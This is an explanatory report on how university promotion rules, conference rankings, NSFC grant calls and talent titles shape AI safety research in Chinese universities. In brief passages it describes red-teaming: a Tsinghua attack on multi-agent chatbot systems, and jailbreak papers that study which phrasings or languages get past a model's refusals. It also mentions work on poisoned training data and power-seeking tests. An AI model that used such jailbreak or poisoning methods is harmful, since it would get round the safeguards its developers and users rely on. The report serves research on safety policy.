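# Academic incentives and the growth of AI alignment and safety research in Chinese universities

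## The two claims and the academic careers behind them

AI safety research is technical work on preventing harm from AI systems. In China, most of the groups that publish it are at universities. A July 2026 report by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that follows the field, listed 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Chinese companies publish far less about safety in their own products. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021 and found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for only 31 of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

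Part of this contrast comes from how people measure it. In an earlier edition of its survey, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI called a group "key" if at least one of its researchers had been among the last two or three authors on at least three safety papers about frontier models. This measure favours institutions whose staff need publications to advance their careers. Companies may run tests and keep the results to themselves. Alex Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests. The outside reviewers for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed no Chinese company in the top three, but they commended several practices that Chinese regulation requires, in an area that includes content labelling and incident reporting.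 The contrast is therefore much better supported for publication than for practice.

Two claims about academic incentives would help to explain the growth of AI safety research in Chinese universities. The first is that the way Chinese universities and funders assess, pay and promote researchers draws them to safety topics. The second is that the same rewards favour methods that make good papers over safety practice that a company could adopt. People often treat them as one claim, but either could be true without the other. A professor who took up safety only out of worry about AI would be a counterexample to the first claim, but would still have to publish to keep the post, so the second could still apply.

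### What counts as safety research

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which causes trouble for anyone who counts papers or reads grant calls. In the field's English usage, safety concerns harm that an AI system does through accident or misuse, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a poison. Security concerns attacks on the system, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training has produced). The usual Chinese phrase for the subject, *rengong zhineng anquan*, includes both. Some translators keep both meanings in English. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, renders the word as "safety/security".

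Some work belongs under both headings in any language. *The State of AI Safety in China* excludes data security and the protection of model weights, but includes the use of AI for cyberattacks and the robustness of models against hostile inputs. A researcher who has spent years finding inputs that fool image classifiers can therefore become a safety researcher by doing the same to chatbots, with little change of method. *Anquan* also covers content control. Tests by Chinese institutes range from checking for outputs that the government considers harmful to the national image to checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. A rise in *anquan* papers could come from any of these kinds of work.

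Three kinds of safety research come up again and again in the Chinese literature:

- **Alignment** means making an AI system's behaviour match human intentions and values. Researchers at Tianjin University, for instance, studied whether developers can control a model's value alignment across languages.
- **Red-teaming** means deliberately probing a model for harmful or forbidden behaviour in order to find its weaknesses. A Tsinghua University group built an attack on systems in which several AI agents work together, using a simulated team of chatbots to threaten the system at several levels and in several roles.
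- **A safety benchmark** is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, by which people compare models on safety. Tianjin's OpenEval includes tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness".

The categories overlap in practice. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China turned their tests for chemical misuse into a red-teaming benchmark that others can run and cite.

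### Four links, each of which can fail

The two claims rest on four statements:

1. Academic careers depend on papers, grants and titles.
2. Safety topics earn these more readily than other AI topics do.
3. Researchers respond by changing topic.
4. The work that earns rewards differs from the work that companies need.

The claim about topics needs the first three to hold together. The claim about methods needs only the first and the last.

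The point that careers depend on papers, grants and titles is the easiest of the four to document, because universities and funders write down many of the rules. It could still be partly wrong, since committees may not apply their own rules and a senior professor with a secure post may be free to ignore them.

It is much harder to show that safety earns these things more readily than other topics. Many safety papers at prestigious conferences would not be enough evidence, because work on another topic, such as faster image generation, might do just as well for the same effort. The whole field of AI has also been growing. Ruibin Bai, a professor at the University of Nottingham Ningbo China, said in *Can China’s universities power it to victory in the global AI race?* (Packer and Huang, 2025) that nearly all Chinese universities had seen heavy investment in AI in the past few years. With that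 investment, the number of safety papers would grow even if safety had no special appeal.

Packer and Huang cite the 2024 AI Index, an annual Stanford survey, for the claim that training costs have shut universities out of building leading models. Attacking or testing somebody else's model is usually far cheaper, so a professor with a small computing budget might choose safety evaluation for that reason. Professors outside China face the same constraint. Cost would then produce much the same papers as a career incentive, even if no rule favoured safety.

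Some researchers had reasons other than career rewards for turning to AI safety. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese interest in the subject to the worries of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. They also describe academics as main channels for policy ideas in China, whom senior leaders often listen to. This gives a professor who wants to shape national policy a motive for safety work apart from promotion. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* offers the plausible conjecture that some experts comment or even publish on safety largely to gain standing among farsighted technical people abroad, which is a different reward from a grant at home.

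The most awkward rival explanation is that people who care about safety have nowhere else to work. Nick Corvino, who lived in Beijing, argues in ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* that China offers no established path into safety work outside "an underfunded PhD track or a handful of positions". He attributes this to restrictive rules on charities and foreign funding. If he is right, safety researchers would gather in universities even if universities rewarded safety no better than other topics. His account doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns the lack of independent organisations more than the hiring plans of AI companies, but it does make the share of groups at universities poor evidence for the claim about topics.

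The last statement, that rewarded work differs from needed work, has an obvious logic. A conference reviewer looks for something new that compares well with earlier methods. A company that runs a chatbot needs tests that fit its own product and someone to repeat and repair them whenever the model changes, but this upkeep makes a poor paper. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025) found that SuperCLUE-Safety, a Chinese benchmark, had not been updated for about a year and a half, while CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, was publishing new results from its own benchmark every quarter. The example only illustrates the point, since a benchmark can lapse for reasons unrelated to academic careers.

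This logic also does not always hold. A defence that stops a common attack may be both publishable and useful, and companies have ways of telling academics what they want. Packer and Huang report that Alibaba's DAMO Academy and Tencent's AI Lab have increased their funding for university-led AI projects, though the projects they describe are in language processing, computer vision and cloud computing, not safety.

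### From doctorate to professor

A Chinese computer scientist begins an academic career with a doctorate in a supervisor's research group. The supervisor's grants usually pay for much of the work, so the supervisor's topic tends to become the student's. The university awards the degree and sets its requirements, which may include published papers. The Ministry of Education has the final say on the programmes public universities offer.

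The next step is a post as a postdoctoral researcher or assistant professor. At many research universities, this comes with an up-or-out contract (*fei sheng ji zou*, roughly "be promoted or leave"), a fixed-term contract that ends unless the researcher wins promotion by a deadline. The university hires and evaluates the researchers. Its committees may count a candidate's papers, or they may instead ask for representative works, a few papers or other results that the candidate submits. The deadline gives young researchers a reason to prefer projects they can finish in time, whatever the topic.

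The university makes the decision, but much of the evidence it uses comes from outsiders. The China Computer Federation, a learned society, ranks conferences and journals, and many universities use its CCF list to grade papers. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the main state funder of basic research, awards grants after other scientists review the proposals. Many institutions now require an NSFC grant for tenure, according to SCCEI's *A Handful of Elite Universities Have Dominated China's Basic Science Funding*, a brief from a Stanford research centre on a 2026 working paper by Ningjie Liu, Dongbo Shi and Jiyu Zhang. At those institutions, a researcher whose proposals the foundation's reviewers keep rejecting is unlikely to get tenure.

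Such grants are scarce. By 2022 China was producing more than two new doctorates in science and engineering for every researcher who won an NSFC grant for the first time. Scientists also rarely move between institutions. SCCEI reports that only 4% of NSFC grant holders had ever held grants at more than one institution, compared with 35% of elite life scientists in the United States. The 4% figure leaves out anyone who lost a post before winning a grant, so it probably understates movement early in a career, but it still suggests that few established researchers escape one university's rules by joining another. The Chinese figures cover all of natural science and engineering. Computer scientists have better options outside academia than most, because technology companies pay more than universities, although Bai says that recent redundancies have sent some people back to academia.

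Chinese academics distinguish two main forms of research money. A **state grant** is competitive government funding, called "vertical" because it comes down from above. A **company contract**, or "horizontal" funding, is money that a firm pays for research. A state grant usually carries the approval of other scientists, while a company contract shows that a customer wanted the work. The more a university counts contracts towards promotion, the more a professor gains from working on a company's problem, and the weaker the claim about methods becomes.

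The university also decides promotion to associate professor and then to full professor. Separately from these ranks, researchers compete for **talent titles**, colloquially called "hats", which are nationally awarded honours or youth grants that raise a researcher's pay, rank and chance of further funding. The NSFC awards some titles and ministries award others, usually to candidates nominated by universities, and learned societies select or nominate young scientists for certain programmes. Competition continues after tenure because the better titles go to people who already have secure posts. A professor who leads a group also needs new grants to support the next set of students, who will work on the topics those grants fund.

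### What the evidence could show

No published study appears to have tested either claim directly. The ideal study would follow researchers at universities that changed their rules at different times, and check whether those offered new rewards moved into safety research sooner than those who were not. Without such a study, the case has to rest on seven kinds of evidence, none of which covers all four links.

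| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Written university rules | Which results count towards a degree or promotion | Whether committees follow the rules |
| Grant calls | That the state offers money for safety topics | Whether the money changed anyone's topic |
| Publication counts | Whether safety grew faster than the rest of AI research | Why it grew |
| Studies of changed rewards | Whether academics alter their output when rewards change | Whether they would switch to safety in particular |
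| Researchers' own accounts | Motives, and the date of a turn to safety | Whether the account is candid or typical |
| Re-tests of published work | Whether a benchmark or defence holds up in other hands | Whether incentives caused any weakness |
| Company records | Adoption: documented use of a result in testing, training, products or written safety procedures | Use that a company never disclosed |

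Personal accounts need particular care because they are vivid and bear directly on motive. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a forum post, connects what Chinese researchers write in their papers with the need to get published, and warns against reading a statement in a Peking University paper as a sign that China's intellectuals take the subject seriously. The post is testimony for the view that academics write what reviewers will accept. Its author knew of only one group doing technical alignment work in China, whereas Concordia AI identified 11 key safety groups in 2024. The two may have used different definitions or written at different times, but one person's view of a field this size is bound to be partial.

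Company records have the opposite fault, because they are formal but may have little to do with what engineers do. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments closely modelled on those that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul. But according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul text had fulfilled it. A signature is weak evidence of what a company does in practice, and even weaker evidence that it has used anything a university produced.

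## What university rules reward: papers, venues and degree requirements

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. The best-known conference grades in China come from the CCF list, which sorts venues into classes A, B and C within each field of computing. A venue's class directly affects reviews for academic rank and performance assessments at Chinese universities, according to Leiphone's trade-press report *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*.

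### How the CCF list grades venues

Xinzhiyuan's *2019版CCF推荐国际学术会议和期刊目录发布!AI领域七大A类会议,你认同吗?* (2019) explains that CCF counted only full conference papers in that year's edition of its list, leaving short papers, demonstrations and workshop papers ungraded. A student who built a tool for testing chatbots and described it in a short demonstration paper would get no credit under the list, even if a company found the tool more useful than a new attack written up as a full paper. This is direct but minor support for the claim that academic rewards favour publishable methods over safety practice.

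CCF changes its top class slowly. Its seven A-class conferences in artificial intelligence were the same in 2019 as in 2015, and its web page, *中国计算机学会推荐国际学术刊物*, still lists those seven, though the page appears to reproduce the previous edition, from 2022. CCF updated the list to a seventh edition in March 2026 and moved IJCAI, a long-established general AI conference, from A to B, according to the copy posted by NeverGpDzy (2026), *CCF Recommended International Academic Conferences and Journals, 7th Edition (Updated March 2026)*. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that CCF had previously left out, is now in A, according to a Shanghai Jiao Tong University staff page of conference deadlines, *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, and an anonymous summary of the grades, *CCF评级AI方向整理*. Users of the forum Zhihu had asked for both changes in 2019.

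Safety researchers also publish at four leading security conferences: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), ACM CCS, USENIX Security and NDSS. All four were in CCF's class A in November 2025, when Beijing Jiaotong University based its own list on CCF's grades. The table compares these grades with those Tsinghua University adopted for its students in 2019.

| Conference | Main subject | CCF class before March 2026 | CCF class since March 2026 | Tsinghua class |
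|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | A | A | A |
| ICML | Machine learning | A | A | A |
| ICLR | Machine learning | Not listed | A | A |
| AAAI | AI in general | A | A | A |
| ACL | Language processing | A | A | A |
| EMNLP | Language processing | B | B | A |
| IJCAI | AI in general | A | B | B |
| S&P, CCS, USENIX Security, NDSS | Security | A | Not confirmed | A |

A venue's grade can change while a paper is under review. Submissions to IJCAI 2026 were due by 19 January, about two months before the new edition of the CCF list. Li, Ai and colleagues' *RegionCache* (2026), on generating images more efficiently, was accepted there, and a faculty page at Northeastern University in Shenyang now lists it as "CCF B". The same page labels the papers near it with their CCF class or journal tier. One academic's page can't establish a national habit, but it shows a researcher presenting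 work in the terms that assessors use.

### How universities adapt the list

Universities copy CCF's grades, change them or add their own. Peking University's list for its AI disciplines, *北京大学智能学科推荐重要期刊和会议列表*, includes every A-class and B-class venue in the latest CCF edition. It adds seven journals, several of them in psychology and neuroscience, and two conferences, one on evolutionary computation and one on speech.

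Peking University uses the latest edition of the CCF list, so CCF's decisions change the university's list without a vote there. ICLR joined this way in 2026. IJCAI's demotion to class B did not affect its standing on the university's list, which doesn't distinguish between classes A and B. The demotion would matter only where a school or committee gives extra weight to class A.

The subcommittee that oversees Tsinghua University's computing degrees adopted its own list, *清华大学计算机学科群推荐学术会议和期刊列表（TH-CPL）* (2019), to set out where students should publish their required research results. The list has two classes across ten research areas, and the subcommittee encourages students to try class A first. Tsinghua put ICLR in class A and IJCAI in class B nearly seven years before CCF did the same. It rates EMNLP, a large language-processing conference that publishes many papers on chatbots, a class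 higher than CCF does. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a separate learned society, also placed ICLR in class A of its *中国人工智能学会推荐国际学术会议* before CCF listed the conference.

Beijing Jiaotong University's 2025 list for its cybersecurity discipline, *北京交通大学“网络空间安全”一级学科推荐国际会议和期刊列表*, combines the CCF and Tsinghua rankings. Its A+ class contains CCF's A-class venues in security, computer architecture and networks. Its A class contains CCF's A-class venues from every other field, everything in Tsinghua's class A, and certain highly ranked journals. The four security conferences are therefore A+, while NeurIPS and ACL are A. EMNLP is also A because of its Tsinghua grade, although CCF ranks it B. An undated list from Southeast University's cybersecurity school similarly puts the four security conferences alone in the first group and the vision conference CVPR in the next.

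The same safety paper can therefore count for more in one department than in another. In a cybersecurity school such as Beijing Jiaotong's, a researcher with a paper on jailbreaks (inputs that get a chatbot to do what its developer trained it to refuse) gains most by sending it to S&P or CCS. At Peking University's AI school, the paper would count equally at NeurIPS or S&P, so the researcher can choose whichever conference seems most likely to accept it.

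Zhejiang University even has a list of recognised international conferences for undergraduates, *浙江大学本科生国际学术会议认定名单(2026版)* (2026), which includes the security conferences CCS, NDSS and USENIX Security as well as the International Marx Congress. Even before starting a doctorate, a student interested in attacks on AI systems can therefore learn that the university recognises certain venues.

### Where a safety paper can go

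A paper on the safety of a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) can often be written for a machine-learning, natural-language-processing or security conference. For a machine-learning conference, a group that finds a new jailbreak can present the attack as an optimisation problem and compare it with earlier algorithms. For a natural-language-processing conference, it can study which phrasings or languages get past the model's refusals. For a security conference, it would define an attacker, say what the attacker knows and show what damage could follow. Each version takes substantial rewriting and perhaps new experiments, but all three can be based on the same central finding.

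The group therefore has many A-class venues to choose from. Of the conferences in the table, NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and ACL are in CCF's current class A, and the four security conferences bring the total to nine if CCF has kept them there. Tsinghua's list has ten because it also puts EMNLP in class A.

Many specialists have fewer highly ranked conferences in their own field. On the CCF page that still shows the previous edition of the list, the main conferences on robotics (ICRA), automated planning and multi-agent systems are all in class B. In its cross-disciplinary field, CCF lists only three A-class conferences, on the web, real-time systems and internet economics, and puts the leading medical-imaging conference in class B. A medical-imaging researcher can still send a suitable paper to AAAI or NeurIPS, but has to interest reviewers from outside the specialism.

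The advantage is much smaller over the most fashionable topics, which a safety researcher would probably otherwise choose. A paper on image generation could go to nine A-class conferences on Tsinghua's list (three in vision, four in machine learning and general AI, and two in graphics and multimedia), compared with ten for a safety paper. These counts are crude, because a conference may formally cover a topic but accept few papers on it. The lists support the view that safety is a good choice for a researcher who needs A-class papers, but they do not show that it is a better choice than image generation.

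The second group of venues does shorten the wait after a rejection. Conferences generally forbid submitting the same paper to two of them at once, so a rejected paper has to wait for the next suitable deadline. Shanghai Jiao Tong's page gives 2026 deadlines of 5 January for ACL, 28 January for ICML, 6 May for NeurIPS, 28 July for AAAI and September for ICLR. A deadline table from China University of Petroleum (2025), which also sorts conferences by CCF class, lists NDSS on 6 August and S&P on 6 November. A research group that can write for both communities rarely has to wait more than about three months to submit to another class A conference. For a researcher on a fixed-term contract, this could matter more than the total number of venues.

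IJCAI 2026's organisers accepted 541 of more than 4,000 papers submitted from China, or about 13%, according to Leiphone, so any one submission was unlikely to succeed. Leiphone also takes the large number of submissions as a sign that people overrate CCF's influence on where Chinese researchers submit. The number is weak evidence for that, because the January deadline came before CCF published IJCAI's lower grade in March. Some authors may have heard that a demotion was coming, but IJCAI 2027 will be the first to open for submissions with the lower grade already published.

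Security conferences also suit some kinds of safety research far better than others. Their reviewers expect papers to involve an attacker, so work on jailbreaks, poisoned training data and stolen models fits easily. A study of whether a model picks up unwanted goals during training, with nobody attacking it, is harder to publish there. If the choice of venues affects what people study, Chinese universities are likely to produce more work on attacks and defences than on alignment in the stricter sense. This is an inference from the lists, and counting published papers can test it.

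### From a venue's grade to a degree or a post

A venue list grades papers by where they are published, and a separate rule must set how many a person needs. Hypothetically, a school might require doctoral students to publish one A-class paper or two B-class papers. Neither Tsinghua's list nor Peking University's sets such a number, so the lists alone can't show how much a student gains from moving a paper from class B to class A, or whether a second A-class paper brings any benefit once the student has met the requirement.

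Tsinghua explicitly links publication venues to doctoral degrees, and the committee that grades the venues also oversees degrees. The university loosened this link in April 2019, when it stopped strictly requiring every doctoral candidate to publish and left more of the decision to individual disciplines. A few months later, the computing subcommittee told assessors that its new list of venues was an important basis for judging students' results but not the only one, and that they should consider a paper's real contribution to science and technology. A student could in principle graduate on strong work that no listed venue had published, though the rule doesn't show how often this happens.

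China's Degree Law, in force since January 2025, requires each institution to set and publish specific degree standards for its disciplines, so requirements can differ between universities. It also allows candidates to defend a practical result instead of a dissertation if their programme allows it. Most computing candidates still write a dissertation, but the provision gives universities a legal basis for awarding a doctorate for, say, a working system that monitors an AI product.

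Deadlines are tighter after the doctorate. An up-or-out contract typically gives an assistant professor about six years to earn promotion, often as two three-year terms, and a new group's first papers may take a year or two to appear. A project that needs four years of access to a company's systems is a serious risk under this contract, but a researcher can build a test set and use it to attack an existing chatbot within months. Much other research on language models is just as quick, so the deadline doesn't favor safety over those topics.

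Some universities and laboratories also paid a direct reward for each paper. *Publish or Impoverish* (2017), by Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu, examined 168 documents on cash rewards at 100 Chinese universities from 1999 to 2016. Rewards ranged from $30 to $165,000 for one paper in a journal indexed by Web of Science, a commercial citation database. By 2016 the average reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was about $44,000. The study covered journals, so it provides limited evidence about a field that publishes mainly at conferences.

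Conference papers could earn rewards as well. LoCCS, a security laboratory, divided its list of recommended venues into one part for guidance and another for rewards, which covered conferences in its classes A and B. The list is undated, but it describes one software-testing conference as promoted from CCF's class B, and CCF moved that conference to class A in 2019. The list therefore probably predates 2019 and, like Quan, Chen and Shu's survey, describes past practice.

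### The reforms of 2018 and 2020

In October 2018 five national bodies, including the science and education ministries, began a campaign against the "four onlys", which meant judging researchers only by papers, professional titles, academic degrees or awards. The Ministry of Education soon added a fifth for universities, judging people only by their talent titles. The ministries objected to relying on one measure alone, and they left universities free to consider papers among other things.

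In February 2020, the two ministries jointly issued more detailed instructions. They told universities to stop using the Science Citation Index (SCI), a commercial index of journals, as a shortcut for judging people. Universities were not to base promotion directly on SCI indicators or make them a precondition for hiring. The ministries advised against requiring a set number of SCI papers for graduation, and told universities to end rewards to individuals and departments tied directly to such papers.

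The science ministry issued its own measures in the same month. For basic research, it asked assessors to rely on representative works, normally no more than five papers, at least a third of them in Chinese journals. For applied research and technology development, papers could not be the main basis of assessment. The ministry also forbade using money from national science programmes to reward publication.

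Under these measures, "high-quality" papers deserved credit, including those presented at top academic conferences in China or abroad. The ministry let each institution's academic committee decide which journals and conferences qualified, but urged it to choose a small number of good ones. A university that kept a short list of elite conferences could therefore reasonably say it was following the reform.

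The instructions also did not fit computing well. SCI indexes journals, while NeurIPS and S&P are conferences, and CCF sets its classes without relying on an SCI count. A computing school could drop every reference to SCI and still ask for papers in CCF's class A. The change would have affected researchers in chemistry or medicine much more, because they publish nearly everything in journals.

### What universities wrote afterwards

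If the reform had ended the rewards for papers, that would be a serious objection to the claims about incentives, because safety research in China grew mostly after 2020 and the old cash rewards could not explain that growth.

University documents issued since then do not support this, at least for the grading of venues. Beijing Jiaotong's list dates from November 2025, more than five years after the instructions, and grades venues from A+ down to B. Its journal grades rely partly on Chinese Academy of Sciences rankings, which sort journals into tiers largely by how often they are cited. A researcher there who wants an A-class journal paper still has good reason to care about citation figures, even though no payment is calculated from them.

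Official bodies have also continued to rank venues. In September 2026 a state institute released a list of 6,132 leading science and technology journals, 353 of them Chinese. Xinhua presented the list as a fair standard of evaluation in *China releases list of world's leading sci-tech journals* (Global Times, 2026). One aim of the list is to give newer journals a better chance, which fits the reform's goal of relying less on established foreign journals. The list changes which journals carry prestige but keeps the practice of ranking them.

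A university could grade venues without rewarding the number of papers. If it asked for three representative works, a fourth paper would bring its author nothing. The reform may well have reduced the reward for publishing many papers while raising the reward for one paper at an A-class conference. Committee members who have never worked on AI safety may find it hard to judge a paper in the field, and the conference's name is an easy substitute for their own judgment. The venue can also determine whether a work is admissible. During a dispute with NeurIPS in March 2026, the China Association for Science and Technology said it would not recognise that year's NeurIPS papers as representative works in applications for its projects, as HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊* (2026) reported.

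Committees may depart from these rules, but the rules show which results a researcher can reasonably expect credit for. For safety researchers in computing, those results still include a full paper at a highly graded conference.

Universities are less certain to reward work for a company, but the 2020 measures made it possible for such work to count. AI safety can plausibly be classed as either basic or applied research. If a university classes a professor's safety work as applied, papers should not be the main test, and a monitoring system that a company actually runs could count for more, whereas a professor whose work is classed as basic will submit up to five representative papers. The claim that academic rewards favour publishable methods is therefore strongest for departments that assess safety as basic research, and much weaker wherever a university applies the ministry's rule for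 applied work as written.

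## What grant calls and talent titles reward

Grant calls are more likely than venue lists to show what, if anything, draws Chinese academics to safety in particular, because funders use them to name the subjects they will pay for. The NSFC has named alignment in at least two recent calls, but the sums were small, and both calls excluded most of the young researchers under the greatest pressure to publish.

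### Two calls that name alignment

In January 2024 the NSFC took applications for a one-year programme of basic research on generative AI. Its guide for applicants, *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南*, offered six grants of 500,000 yuan each, or 3 million yuan in all, for work from March 2024 to February 2025. The NSFC listed six research directions:

1. how abilities such as multi-step reasoning emerge in large models
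2. new and more efficient network architectures
3. efficient training and inference
4. strategies for aligning large models with human values and making them safe
5. automatic evaluation of what models generate
6. models for particular industries and professions

The NSFC wanted alignment techniques that work in new situations, withstand attack and train stably. It also wanted scoring standards and datasets for evaluating models on six qualities, including factual accuracy and the handling of long documents. The second request is close to commissioning a benchmark, but harmlessness is only one of the six.

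There were six grants for six directions, so each direction probably received one, though the NSFC did not promise that. If so, alignment received 500,000 yuan, a sixth of the money. Counting all of the evaluation direction as safety work would raise the share to a third, but that would be an overestimate because most of that direction has little to do with safety.

The NSFC's next call was more than ten times as large. In December 2024 it took applications under *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南*, a programme on data science and the frontiers of AI. It planned 10 to 15 projects, averaging 2 to 3 million yuan each, with 35 million yuan in total for 2025 and 2026. The twelve directions fall into three strands:

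- **Data science for AI:** analysing the structure of complex data, synthesising scarce data, building reliable datasets with expert knowledge in them, and combining data of different levels of detail.
- **Generative AI:** lighter models for small devices, models that recognise and respond to emotion, models that mix text with sound and video, world models (simulations of physical surroundings), and industry models built on new architectures.
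- **Governance and safety:** evaluating whether people can trust AI agents, making models inherently safe and controllable, and detecting generated content while aligning models with values and ethics.

In the governance and safety strand, *anquan* can cover a wide range of work. Under "inherent safety", the NSFC asked for research on why models are fragile and how to detect abnormal behaviour, but also for watermarks and fingerprints that protect a developer's copyright in a model. The work on agents includes privacy risks and new methods of attack. The last direction combines red-teaming and value alignment with detecting AI-generated content and repairing unfair outputs. Applicants did not have to cover everything in a direction, so a group could have won this money for detecting fake images without doing any alignment research.

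If the NSFC funded one project in each direction, it would fund twelve projects at about 2.9 million yuan each, which fits its plan. The governance and safety strand would then receive 8.75 million yuan, a quarter of the total. A stricter count would include only the direction with red-teaming and alignment, which would receive about 2.9 million yuan, a twelfth of the total.

Funding for alignment therefore probably grew between the two calls, from 500,000 yuan for one year to perhaps 1.5 million yuan a year for two years. Its share of the programme probably shrank, because the rest grew faster. Two calls with different purposes cannot establish a trend, but they give no sign that the NSFC was shifting its AI funding towards alignment.

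Neither guide sets a minimum number of papers or requires anyone to put the results into use. For the larger programme, the NSFC asked applicants to show tests on Chinese hardware and software and to plan an open-source release of their algorithms and models. It also encouraged universities, institutes and companies to apply together. Although companies could take part, these terms slightly favour publishable methods, because a research paper with public code meets them more easily than a monitoring system that a company wants to keep confidential.

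Both calls required the lead applicant to hold a senior professional title, which in Chinese universities normally means associate professor or above, and barred postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from leading a project. An assistant professor without a senior title could join someone else's team but couldn't win the grant in their own name. The calls may therefore have drawn established professors and then their students into safety research, but they offered much less to young academics on up-or-out contracts.

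### Safety in the larger AI programmes

The NSFC also runs a long-term programme on explainable and general-purpose AI, one of 17 major research plans listed in NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026). None of the 11 directions in the programme's 2026 guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南*, is mainly about safety, although researchers who can explain what a model is doing have a better chance of noticing when it goes wrong. Several directions are about using AI in science and engineering, such as the design of fusion reactors and aircraft engines.

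One research direction, on world models, includes risk assessment and safe decision-making. Another, on how neural networks learn, could produce knowledge useful to safety researchers. A determined applicant could fit some safety work into either. The programme's core problems were the same a year earlier. The *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as the principles of deep learning, new AI methods, and the use of those methods in science.

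In its 2026 guide, the NSFC listed seven directions for medium-sized grants but planned only about five awards, so a listed direction may receive no money. The estimates above for the two calls that name alignment could be wrong for the same reason.

The government's national major programme on next-generation AI has more practical aims. *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026) lists six tasks, mostly about building AI systems, data and computing power for scientists. One task, which is safety work in a broad sense, is to develop tools that detect and correct a model's false statements in scientific work, including invented citations and experiments that nobody could carry out. Up to three competing teams would work on it, in a round of up to 43 projects.

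The programme office set detailed targets for those teams, none of which is a number of papers. The teams must catch at least 90% of false citations, reduce the average rate of false statements by at least 15% in the main uses, and build a benchmark covering ten or more specialised fields. They must also use the tools in three research fields and supply records that let others repeat the corrections.

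This grant is the best evidence in the calls against the claim that academic rewards favour publishable methods over usable ones, because the professor who wins it has to deliver working software and maintain it well enough to pass repeated tests. However, the users would be scientists on a state platform, and a tool that catches invented citations would do little to stop a public chatbot from explaining how to make a poison.

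Younger researchers can lead projects in the programme, as leaders need only a doctorate or a senior title and must have been born in 1966 or later, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026). Money is the bigger obstacle, because a team must raise at least four yuan from other sources for every yuan from the central government. Few assistant professors could do that without backing from a company or a large institute.

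| Programme | Planned projects | Central funding | Part about safety | Who can lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC generative AI, 2024–25 | 6 | 3 million yuan | 1 of 6 directions, plus some of the evaluation work | Senior title |
| NSFC data science and AI, 2025–26 | 10–15 | 35 million yuan | 3 of 12 directions, 1 of them naming alignment | Senior title |
| NSFC explainable AI, 2027–29 | About 9 | 22–30 million yuan | None of 11 directions | Senior title |
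| National major programme, first round of 2026 | Up to 43 | Not stated in the guide | 1 of 6 tasks, up to 3 projects | Senior title or doctorate |

Safety is a small priority by any of these measures. Even the whole data science and AI programme has only 35 million yuan (about $5 million) over two years, while the NSFC pays out roughly $4.5 billion a year, according to SCCEI. Chinese experts have discussed setting minimum funding for safety research, but none of the four guides contains such a minimum.

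These figures leave out safety research that the NSFC funds through its ordinary grants. The NSFC could spend much more on safety through those grants than through its special calls. But that spending would be weaker evidence that the state steers academics towards safety, because applicants for ordinary grants choose their own topics.

A line about safety in an NSFC call may still influence a professor's plans more than its size suggests, because safety research in China has so few other funders. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety, while independent safety work in China has almost no money. Even China's large state-backed institutes treat safety as one duty among many.

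Some newer schemes are meant for research that ordinary reviewers would turn down. *关于征集2026年度重大非共识项目立项建议的通告* (2026), a September notice from the NSFC's information sciences department, invited proposals for "non-consensus" projects worth 1 to 10 million yuan each. Proposals had to be important, risky and controversial among experts. Unusual ideas about controlling very capable AI could qualify, along with those on unrelated topics such as radar.

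The Chinese Academy of Sciences is also trying out assessments that put less emphasis on papers and short-term results, according to Global Times' *China steps up frontier science push with new program*. The program's first ten projects are on questions such as dark matter and synthetic cells. If the approach spread to computing, researchers would have less incentive to publish quickly, but safety researchers have little reason to count on that so far.

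### Talent titles

Talent titles reward a person's record and promise, and a researcher can win one for work on almost any topic. The main ladder for young scientists is the NSFC's youth grants, now called classes C, B and A. The table gives their former names and the usual age limits and grant sizes in recent rounds.

| Class | Former name | Age limit for men | Age limit for women | Usual grant |
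|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Young Scientists Fund | Under 35 | Under 40 | 300,000 yuan over 3 years |
| B | Excellent Young Scientists Fund | Under 38 | Under 40 | 2 million yuan over 3 years |
| A | National Science Fund for Distinguished Young Scholars | Under 45 | Under 48 | 4 million yuan over 5 years in most fields |

Classes B and A are full "hats", but people do not usually use that word for class C, which is an entry-level grant. Under the NSFC's application rules in *2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南*, a researcher can win each class only once, apart from extensions to class A. A researcher who reaches the age limit without an award can no longer win that title, so the timing of an application is important.

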